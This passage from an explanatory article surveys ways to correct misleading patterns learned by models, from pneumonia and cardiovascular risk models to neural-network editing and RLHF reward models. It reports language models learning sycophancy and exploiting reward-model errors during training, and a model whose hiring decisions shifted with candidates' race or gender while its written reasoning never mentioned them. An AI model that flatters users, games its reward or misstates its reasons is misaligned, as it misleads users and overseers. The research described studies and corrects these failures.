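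The researchers also trained many models on smaller samples. The rules improved the AUC with only 100 or 200 patients and made no clear difference with 300 to 8,000, as one would expect if the rules mostly removed noise. An unconstrained neural network and an unconstrained boosted-tree model also learned quite different curves for cancer stage from the same data, so some of the odd shapes probably came from the training method. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) likewise reports little difference in AUC for a neural network that reads sequences of events. In five tests where the constrained network could represent the true pattern, its AUC differed from the best unconstrained network's by −0.0004 to +0.0023.

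### Taking a coefficient from clinical trials

A monotone rule sets only the direction of an effect. If randomised trials have measured the effect's size, a developer can fix its coefficient at the measured value and let training choose the others. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for drugs that lower blood pressure. Its models use the records of four million people in Britain to predict the risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years.

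They give the example of Jane, a 65-year-old woman with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model put her risk at 15.32% without the drugs and 17.68% with them, as though the drugs were harmful. Sperrin and colleagues say that such models commonly get the direction wrong. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people they think are at risk, and the records don't contain everything that worried the doctor, such as many years of untreated high blood pressure, so taking the drugs is a sign of risk that the records don't show. The same confounding by treatment that made a dangerous condition look safe in the pneumonia records makes a helpful treatment look harmful here.

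With the coefficient fixed at the value from trials, Jane's risk was 17.25% without the drugs and 12.79% with them. The developers of the pneumonia model could not have fixed a coefficient this way, because they had no record of treatments and saw no ethical way to run a trial.

Fixing a coefficient reduces accuracy for the same reason any other constraint does. Ordinary training would choose the value that best fits the records, which reflects whatever the drugs indicate about hidden danger, and a fixed value discards that information. Kriuk's upper limit does not apply here because a model that ignores the drugs gives them a coefficient of zero, which breaks the rule. A model with a badly chosen fixed value can therefore do worse than one without the feature.

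Fixing the single coefficient did little harm in this case, but it caused a problem at the next appointment. Suppose Jane starts taking the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The model now estimates her risk on treatment at 11.05%, instead of the 12.79% it originally predicted. It has counted the drugs' benefit twice, once through the fixed coefficient and again through her lower blood pressure. Sperrin and colleagues solved this by continuing to use her blood pressure from before treatment.

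That becomes impractical with many possible treatments, so another model fixes the effects of blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index instead. In this model, each extra unit of blood pressure multiplies the rate of disease by 1.025. A doctor can then estimate the benefit of any treatment from how much it changes these three measurements. But fixing three important coefficients increased the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points.

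Their *two-component model* avoids most of this loss by separating two questions. An ordinary model, with no fixed effects for these measurements, estimates the patient's risk at her first visit. A second part, based on published estimates of cause and effect, then adjusts for any later change:

risk score now = risk score from the first visit + Σ (causal effect of each measurement) × (its change since then).

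The risk score here is the logarithm of the disease rate. If Jane's blood pressure falls by 20, the model multiplies her rate by about 0.61. The first part may still contain a misleading coefficient for the drugs, but doctors don't use it to compare treatments.

| Model | Jane's risk without the drugs | Jane's risk with the drugs | Average calibration gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.32% | 17.68% | 0.1 |
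| Drug effect fixed | 17.25% | 12.79% | 0.1 |
| Effects of three measurements fixed | 18.71% | 11.95% | 0.5 |
| Two components | 16.88% | 10.74% | 0.1 |

In the last two rows, the risk with the drugs assumes that they lower her blood pressure to 120. If they lowered it only to 130, the two-component model would predict a risk of 13.49%.

The two-component model has drawbacks. Clinics must keep the measurements from the first visit, although the date of that visit is often arbitrary. The model also attributes every later change to treatment, so it cannot account for blood pressure that rises naturally with age. Sperrin and colleagues recommend it over the model with three fixed effects only when the gain in accuracy is large and matters for the decision.

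The trial results may also be wrong for the people the model covers. A drug might work differently in the general population than in a trial. Even if it works equally well for everyone, the average effect measured in a trial is usually not the right value for a model that includes other features, because rates and odds do not average in a simple way.

The calibration figures cannot reveal such errors because they assume that the imported effects are correct. No one can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so Sperrin and colleagues used those effects to calculate the missing outcomes. They also tried giving extra weight to people who stayed on one course of treatment, which does not require this assumption. This method suggested that the two-component model was poorly calibrated, but it also estimated treatment effects in the wrong direction, probably because of the hidden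 differences between treated and untreated people that had biased the ordinary model.

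## How is a neural network corrected when no single term holds the pattern?

Editing a curve or fixing a coefficient requires a model that represents each feature's effect in one identifiable place. A neural network usually spreads that effect over many weights, which also carry the effects of other features. The network consists of layers of units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by different weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the result on.

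A network with only two units already shows the difficulty. Let "old" and "asthma" each be 1 or 0, and let

u₁ = max(0, 2 × old − asthma),

u₂ = max(0, asthma − old),

risk score = u₁ − 0.5 × u₂.

Asthma lowers the risk score by 0.5 for a young patient and by 1 for an old one. If a developer deletes the first unit to remove asthma's influence, old patients without asthma score no higher than young ones, and asthma still lowers a young patient's score by 0.5.

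In this example, the developer could still cut asthma's connections to both units, or average asthma out of the predictions as insurers do with gender. But both methods work only because asthma has its own input column. When the input is a photograph or a doctor's letter, the network receives pixels or words and infers from them that a patient has asthma. Researchers have developed four main ways to correct such a network: penalising it for using certain inputs, retraining only its last layer, removing a concept from its internal calculations, and rewriting its weights.

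Researchers have mostly tested these methods on patterns that are easier to judge than the asthma one. For example, a network may learn to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them, which is a real pattern in the data if most photographs of waterbirds show water. But a duck in a field is still a waterbird, so researchers can collect photographs of waterbirds on land and measure whether a correction helps. They can't test the asthma pattern this way, because nobody can observe how a treated asthmatic would have fared at home.

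### Penalising the use of chosen inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a network to avoid inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant. They cite the asthma pattern as a motivation, although they describe it as a pattern in readmissions instead of deaths. To measure how much a network relies on an input, they use the *input gradient*, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. Training then minimises

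L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first part is the usual loss. For case n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the right answer and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to k. The second part is the new penalty. Aₙ_d is 1 if the expert has marked input d as irrelevant in case n and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to the gradients of marked inputs. The third part penalizes large network weights θ, a common protection against overfitting. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

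Their clearest test used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When training penalized the network for relying on the pixels in the square, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, which is what the same network gets on digits without squares. A network that ignores the squares should also get about 96% when the shade reveals the digit, so the correction probably lowers accuracy by three or four percentage points on images like those in the training data.

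In a second test, the researchers combined flower measurements with breast tumour measurements, so that either set could predict the label. The ordinary network was 92% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After they penalised the network's use of the flower measurements, removing them made almost no difference to its accuracy.

Developers usually choose the strength of a penalty by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. That fails here because the held-out data contain the same pattern, so a model that uses it scores better. Ross and colleagues recommend raising the penalty's strength, λ₁, until the usual loss and the new penalty are about equally large. In their tests, setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value made the network's predictions no better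 than guesses.

The expert doesn't need to mark every case. In a test on tiny coloured images that either of two rules could classify, marking about 5% of the training images made the network switch rules. Only 50 marked images, or 0.2%, were enough when every training batch included some of them.

If no expert knows which inputs to mark, the developer can train one network, then train another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first used most, and repeat. An expert can then choose among networks that use different clues. On the digits, the second network ignored the grey squares, but some later ones relied on them again.

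The method suits a misleading clue that is confined to one part of each image. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, mention networks that were supposed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. A radiologist could mark the token on each image, but a difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners would be much harder to mark because it affects every pixel, including those that show the lungs.

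Penalising the asthma input would do much the same as dropping its column, since the network could still recover the pattern from wheezing. The penalty might not stop the network from using asthma directly either, because it measures how the output changes close to the recorded values, which for asthma are only 0 and 1. The output could be flat near both values and still drop between them.

### Retraining only the last layer

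The early layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when a network makes poor predictions because its last layer gives too much weight to the wrong numbers, the early layers have often still learned to produce the right ones.

The main example is a set of artificial photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the type of bird. A network trained on these images was right only 73.8% of the time for its worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network was right 93.7% of the time for its worse type of bird, close to the 94.7% achieved by a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The original network had learned to recognise the birds, but when the bird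 and background conflicted, it sometimes classified the image by the background.

Researchers first train the network on all the data. They then discard its last layer and collect a small set of cases in which every combination of label and misleading feature, such as waterbirds on land, is equally common. Finally, they train a new last layer on this balanced set, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression and takes minutes even for large networks. They repeat this last step with ten balanced samples and average the weights.

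The table shows the results on four standard tests. The overall figures weight each group by how common it was in the training data, so they show how much accuracy the correction loses if the pattern holds as often as it did there.

| Task | Misleading clue | Overall accuracy, before → after | Accuracy for the worst group, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 98.1% → 94.2% | 74.9% → 92.9% |
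| Blond hair or not | Gender | 95.3% → 91.3% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| How two sentences are related | Words such as "no" and "never" | 82.8% → 82.1% | 65.9% → 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of gender, religion and similar traits | 92.1% → 87.2% | 55.6% → 70.1% |

On photographs that resemble the training data, the corrected bird model makes about three times as many mistakes as the uncorrected one (5.8% instead of 1.9%). The correction is worthwhile for someone who expects more birds in unusual places, or for whom mistakes about those birds are especially serious. On these tests, the method did about as well as the best methods that retrain the whole network, which take far more computing time.

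Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have learned the right clue. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or a truck in its bottom half, and the goal was for the network to classify images by the vehicle. The network learned too little about vehicles for a new last layer to use when the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly, but it learned enough when the digit was wrong in even 1% of the training images.

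Training a new last layer also does less to correct patterns that are spread throughout the network. Networks trained on ordinary photographs tend to identify objects by texture more than by shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard network chose by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. The new layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

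In the invented pneumonia cohort, this method would remove the asthma pattern. Only 75 asthmatics died, so a balanced sample would contain 75 asthmatics who died, 75 who survived, and the same numbers of patients without asthma. Half of each group in this sample died, so asthma would no longer predict death. Once its predictions were adjusted to the real death rate, the model would give every patient a 10.65% risk of death. Like the monotone rule, balancing would stop the model from rating asthmatics as lower risk but would not make it rate them as higher risk.

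### Removing a concept from inside the network

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called *activations*, which give the position of a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers have found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in this space, so that the activations for texts about women lie further along it than those for texts about men. If a developer can find the direction, she can remove this difference before later layers use it.

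*Linear erasure* does this by making the average activations of the two groups identical. The work on LEACE, a method summarised in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), showed that no linear formula can then recover the concept. A nonlinear formula still might. For example, if all men have the value 0, and women are evenly divided between −1 and 1, both groups average 0, but ignoring the minus sign separates them. Later layers of a network can perform this kind of calculation.

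The developer also has to know in advance which concept to erase. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to correct a network without knowing this, and without any examples that broke the misleading pattern. They trained a classifier on short biographies to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so nothing in the data showed whether the task was to recognise profession or gender. The team was partly thinking of language models trained on human approval, where approval and good behaviour may be equally hard to separate.

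The classifier used the activations of a small language model. Single units in such a model rarely correspond to anything a person can name. The researchers therefore trained *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large collection:

activations = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + error.

Each vᵢ is a direction, which the paper calls a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present in the text. Most of the fᵢ are zero. The constant b is the same for every text, and the error is whatever the sum leaves out. Unlike single units, many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as feminine words in biographies.

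The team estimated how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero, and found 67 that mattered. A person looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession. The researchers set those 55 to zero and, in a further version, retrained the classifier on the original data with those features still set to zero.

They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They report how often its output matched a person's profession and how often it matched their gender. The accuracies in the second and third columns of the table follow from these two figures.

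| Classifier | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The correction therefore lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points on people like those in the training data, or four after retraining, and more than tripled accuracy on the others. The retrained classifier came close to one trained on balanced data. Retraining didn't bring gender back through the remaining features, even though gender still predicted the profession perfectly. The output matched gender slightly less often after retraining than before.

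The human review resembles the doctors' check of the pneumonia model's curves, and reviewing 67 features is about as much work as reviewing 46 curves and ten pairs. But the doctors could see everything their model did, while the autoencoders left 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a misleading pattern could remain in that part. When the researchers tried to review the network's own units instead, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Their model had 70 million weights, hundreds of times fewer than the language models in the hiring experiments below.

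### Hiring decisions by language models

Karvonen and Marks removed race and gender from larger language models that were screening job applicants. They gave the models real CVs from people in IT and changed only the names and pronouns. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for short, simple instructions, but bias appeared when they added realistic details, such as a company description or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then recommended Black candidates more often than White ones and women more often than men, by up to 12 percentage points, despite the warnings against bias.

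Nobody knows whether this bias comes from a pattern in the text the models learned from, so it may not be a faithful association. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's statements about diversity had caused it, but the bias remained when they deleted those statements. The bias was also hard to detect from the models' explanations. On 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

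To correct a model, they first average its activations over texts about each group, such as White and Black people. The difference between the two averages gives the direction for race. They divide each number in it by that number's usual spread, so that a few very large activations don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u. They then find the point b halfway between the two groups along u and replace every set of activations v with

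v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. If White candidates average 3 along this direction and Black candidates average 1, then b is 2, and the formula moves every candidate to 2 while leaving all other directions unchanged. The researchers do the same for gender. They apply the correction in every layer and at every word while the model is running, so they don't need to retrain it.

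The researchers tested this on four models whose activations they could access. It reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked on CVs with no names, which revealed race only through membership of a college's alumni group, so it achieved more than deleting names would have. It worked on these CVs even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts in which race was explicit.

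The table shows side effects on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on the share of all candidates the models accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU score, before → after | Candidates accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

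General ability fell only slightly in three of the four models. The paper attributes the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but this probably cannot explain the last row, where the smallest model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. If the less favoured group rose to the level of the other, the average would rise by half the gap between them, or about six points for the largest gap in either race or gender. The correction therefore probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to remove, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

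The method can also break a model. The Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers when the researchers set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint. An employer who uses a model through a company's website usually can't access its activations, so only the company could apply the correction.

Of the tests of the four methods, these experiments come closest to real decisions, because they measure whom a model would invite. The corrected models treat identical CVs more equally, but since nobody was hired, the experiments cannot show whether the models choose people who would do the job better.

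### Rewriting a fact in the weights

The fourth method changes the weights themselves. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find out where a language model stores facts. They gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the name so that the model was less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this made the right answer more likely again. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single set of activations in a middle layer, at the end of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

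This suggested that certain middle layers work like a lookup table. Each of these layers contains a grid of weights, W, that turns a list of numbers identifying the subject (the key, k) into another list describing what the model associates with that subject (the value, Wk). To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the developer has to change W so that the same key produces a different value.

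Their method, called ROME, first finds the key k\* by running the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the activations. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the layer now produces the new value for the Space Needle. For any other key k, the value changes by

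(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The fraction measures how much the other key overlaps with the edited one. If it is 0.1 for another Seattle landmark, that landmark's value shifts by a tenth of the full change, and if it is 0, the value stays the same. Mathematicians call this kind of edit a *rank-one* update because every row of the grid changes by a multiple of the same list of numbers.

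Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, so that any new preference for a false answer had to come from the edit. Across 7,500 separate edits to the model GPT-2 XL, the share of cases in which it preferred the false answer rose from 22.2% to 100%, and with rephrased questions it reached 96.4%. For similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, the share of right answers fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%.

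But each edit changes a fact in only one direction. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model may still name it as Seattle's landmark, and correcting that takes a second edit. The team presented ROME as a research tool that edits one fact at a time, not as a practical way to train models, and did not study other kinds of belief, such as logical or numerical ones.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, adds

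Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to the weights. K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, and R contains the differences between the values they should produce and the values they produce now. C₀ represents the keys already stored. A larger C₀ protects old facts better but makes the new ones less exact. MEMIT also divides the change among several layers, so that no single layer has to change much.

| GPT-J after 10,000 edits | Edited facts correct | Rephrased questions correct | Unrelated facts correct |
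|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT, all at once | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

### What many edits do to a model

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three models and measured eight abilities unrelated to the edited facts, such as arithmetic and summarising. The abilities tended to decline as edits accumulated. With one method, which adjusts individual units, a single edit reduced them all to nearly zero. Gu and colleagues found that the edits changed the weights too much and fitted the new facts too closely. They proposed RECT, which keeps only the largest relative changes.

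Even the successful edits were less reliable than they seemed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct models' wrong answers. Earlier studies had reported success rates of around 96%, but when the edited models had to answer without help, the average success rate for one model was 38.5%.

Much of the difference came from how the earlier studies tested the models. For example, an edit might be meant to make a model say that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. The usual test supplied "Horacio" before the model predicted the next word, even if the model would have begun with another name. It also cut off the answer at the length of the correct one, which hid any errors that followed. With realistic testing, only about 10% of edits still worked after 1,000 consecutive edits.

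Editing methods have improved since then, at least in their developers' own tests. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that medical edits with MEMIT made some models produce random punctuation, while a newer method, AlphaEdit, preserved most general abilities after 100 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that most methods caused a sharp decline after 5,000 edits, but that after 10,000 edits with its own method, the model did about as well as before on most general tasks.

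*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why some recent methods survive so many edits. These methods calculate each change from the activations for the new fact and a measure of how the layer's output should change. They first normalize both by subtracting the running average over all edits so far and dividing by the running spread. Under the paper's assumptions, this keeps the changes small and makes successive ones point in nearly unrelated directions, so a new edit does little damage to earlier ones. Performance collapsed when the team left out this step. When they included it, early edits made later ones more successful, because the running averages became more accurate.

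Long passages are harder to edit into a model than single facts. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduced MOSE, a method that preserved a model's general abilities through long series of short factual edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on another model with edits written as free text, and the model's scores on three language tasks fell to nearly zero within 500 edits. Another method, RECT, failed within 100. With ManiEdit's own method, the scores stayed within one or two percentage points of the unedited model's after 500 edits. A method that is safe for one kind of edit may therefore be unsafe for another. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) also found that the performance of models that read medical images generally got worse as the number of edits rose from 1 to 200.

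Researchers built these methods mostly to update facts, such as who holds an office, but some have tried other uses. *CounterMoral* (2026) edits moral judgements, mainly in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) removes memorised text. In all this work, an edit succeeds if the model gives the intended answer and keeps its other abilities. That is weak evidence that people who rely on the model will make safer decisions. A developer could edit a language model to say that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and it might still advise sending an asthmatic patient home, because its advice may not depend on the edited fact. To find out, the developer would have to describe many patients to the model, with and without asthma, and compare its advice before and after the edit.

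## Should a model trained on human ratings be made to agree with them less?

Language models are trained partly on human ratings. Developers ask people, called raters, to compare pairs of answers to the same question, and then train the model to write the kind of answer the raters preferred. If raters tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the model learns to write those too. The ratings really do contain this preference, so correcting it means making the model agree less with the raters.

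### From comparisons to rewards

Raters can't compare every answer a language model writes during training, so developers first train a *reward model* to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number, r, called its reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

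If two answers have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing each one. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing it. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

Developers can then use the reward model in two ways. In *best-of-N* sampling, the language model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If this works perfectly, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

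(its original probability) × e^(βr),

where a larger β means stronger training.

Suppose raters' choices follow a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer plus 0.6 for every hundred words. A wrong 300-word answer gets 1.8 and a correct 100-word answer gets 1.6, so raters prefer the wrong one 55% of the time. If the language model gave the two answers equally often before training, training with β = 10 amplifies the raters' slight preference, and the model then gives the wrong answer 88% of the time.

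Without the length term, the wrong answer scores 0 and the correct one scores 1.0, and the same training makes the language model give the correct answer almost every time. The corrected reward model matches the raters' choice on only 45% of such pairs, down from 55%. When both answers are correct and one is 200 words longer, raters choose the longer one 77% of the time, but the corrected model scores the two equally and so predicts their choice no better than chance. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore falls, just as the pneumonia model's score should fall when someone corrects the asthma term.

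### What raters favour

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features of answers to predict raters' choices in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters preferred assertive answers and that assertiveness distorted their judgement of errors. Raters may therefore reward confidence without meaning to.

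More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than people often assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer in three datasets agreed with the user. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

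| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of this preference is sensible, because an answer should agree with a user who is right. Removing all of it would make the reward model worse. The results in the last column are more worrying, but they differ so much among the three groups of raters that no single correction would suit all of them.

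Reward models can also exaggerate raters' preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more flattering, vaguer, heavier in jargon or more like a list, then compared people's choices between the versions with those of reward models. On average, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36). Removing this exaggeration should bring a reward model closer to raters' judgement.

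Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer had one of the features. The reward models' disagreement with the majority of people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But for flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already chose flattering answers less often than people did. The researchers call this overcorrection because they treat people's choices as the standard. A developer who thinks people are too easily flattered might want this result.

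### Removing the effect of length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) removed a direction for length from the activations of five reward models, much as other researchers erased gender from language models. They found the direction by comparing short and long correct answers to the same maths questions. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3% on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder test in which reward models must pick the best answer. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to maths questions, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

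The loss on RewardBench 2 looks small, but the benchmark is not a sample of the comparisons these reward models learned from, so it doesn't show how much less they agree with their own raters. Some already had little preference for length. Developers had trained several newer models on data chosen to remove it, and these sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The new correction slightly raised their scores for long answers.

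Other methods have reduced the effect of length without making the language model worse. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length, the lowest of the methods it compared, and no loss of reasoning or knowledge in the language models trained this way. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) instead rescaled the reward during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of one model's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or parts of words). With rescaling, the average was 1,178 tokens and the model's score on a test of chat quality still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length was unnecessary.

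A cruder correction made a model less accurate and more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that fell as answers grew longer. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The penalty didn't affect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

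Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged expressions of doubt, which add length and which reward models already score lower. Fein and colleagues had found that putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The effect resembles what happened when Khani and Liang removed hair colour from their lipstick model, which then relied more on earrings.

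Answer length is also connected with agreement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person who wrote the post were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalizing length could therefore encourage a model to side with its user, although the researchers found no clear change in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in their training experiment.

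### Removing the effect of agreement

Agreement is harder to remove than length because a reward model should still favour agreement when the user is right. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or causing other problems.

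Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favor agreement with a user's false belief only on some questions. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on these questions as N grew, and less common on the rest.

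They propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from answers that endorse a false belief. It should be just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common than they were originally:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)).

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the language model's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the average over its correcting ones. In the earlier example, suppose the wrong answer, with a reward of 1.8, endorses the user's belief. The penalty is then 0.2, which makes the two rewards equal, so the language model keeps giving each answer half the time.

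Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty departs from the raters' choices as little as possible but leaves the original rate of agreement unchanged. They have not trained a language model with it. Applying the penalty would require a program that recognises when the user is wrong and the answer endorses the error, and a language model in training may learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

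### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better language model?

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a language model very slowly. Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between the answers the language model is likely to give. If those answers all get nearly the same reward, training is slow even when they are ranked perfectly. A loss of accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore not always a reason to avoid a correction.

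One experiment tested this by using a large reward model in place of people's true preferences. It compared five imperfect reward models with a copy of the large model that ranked all answers in the same order but gave them rewards much closer together. The copy was therefore perfectly accurate, but it improved the language model more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across the reward models, the gain after one round of training correlated at 0.83 with the spread of the rewards and at −0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of answers.

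The reward model's accuracy still matters. When training with an imperfect reward model went on long enough, the true quality of the language model's answers stopped improving and sometimes fell, because the language model had learned to exploit the reward model's errors. For best-of-N sampling, which uses only the reward model's ranking of the answers, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

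Tests of finished language models also show a loose connection between a reward model's benchmark score and the performance of the language model trained with it. *RewardBench 2* lists six reward models with benchmark scores between 59.9 and 68.7, but the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual tastes, compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the results of reinforcement learning. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order.

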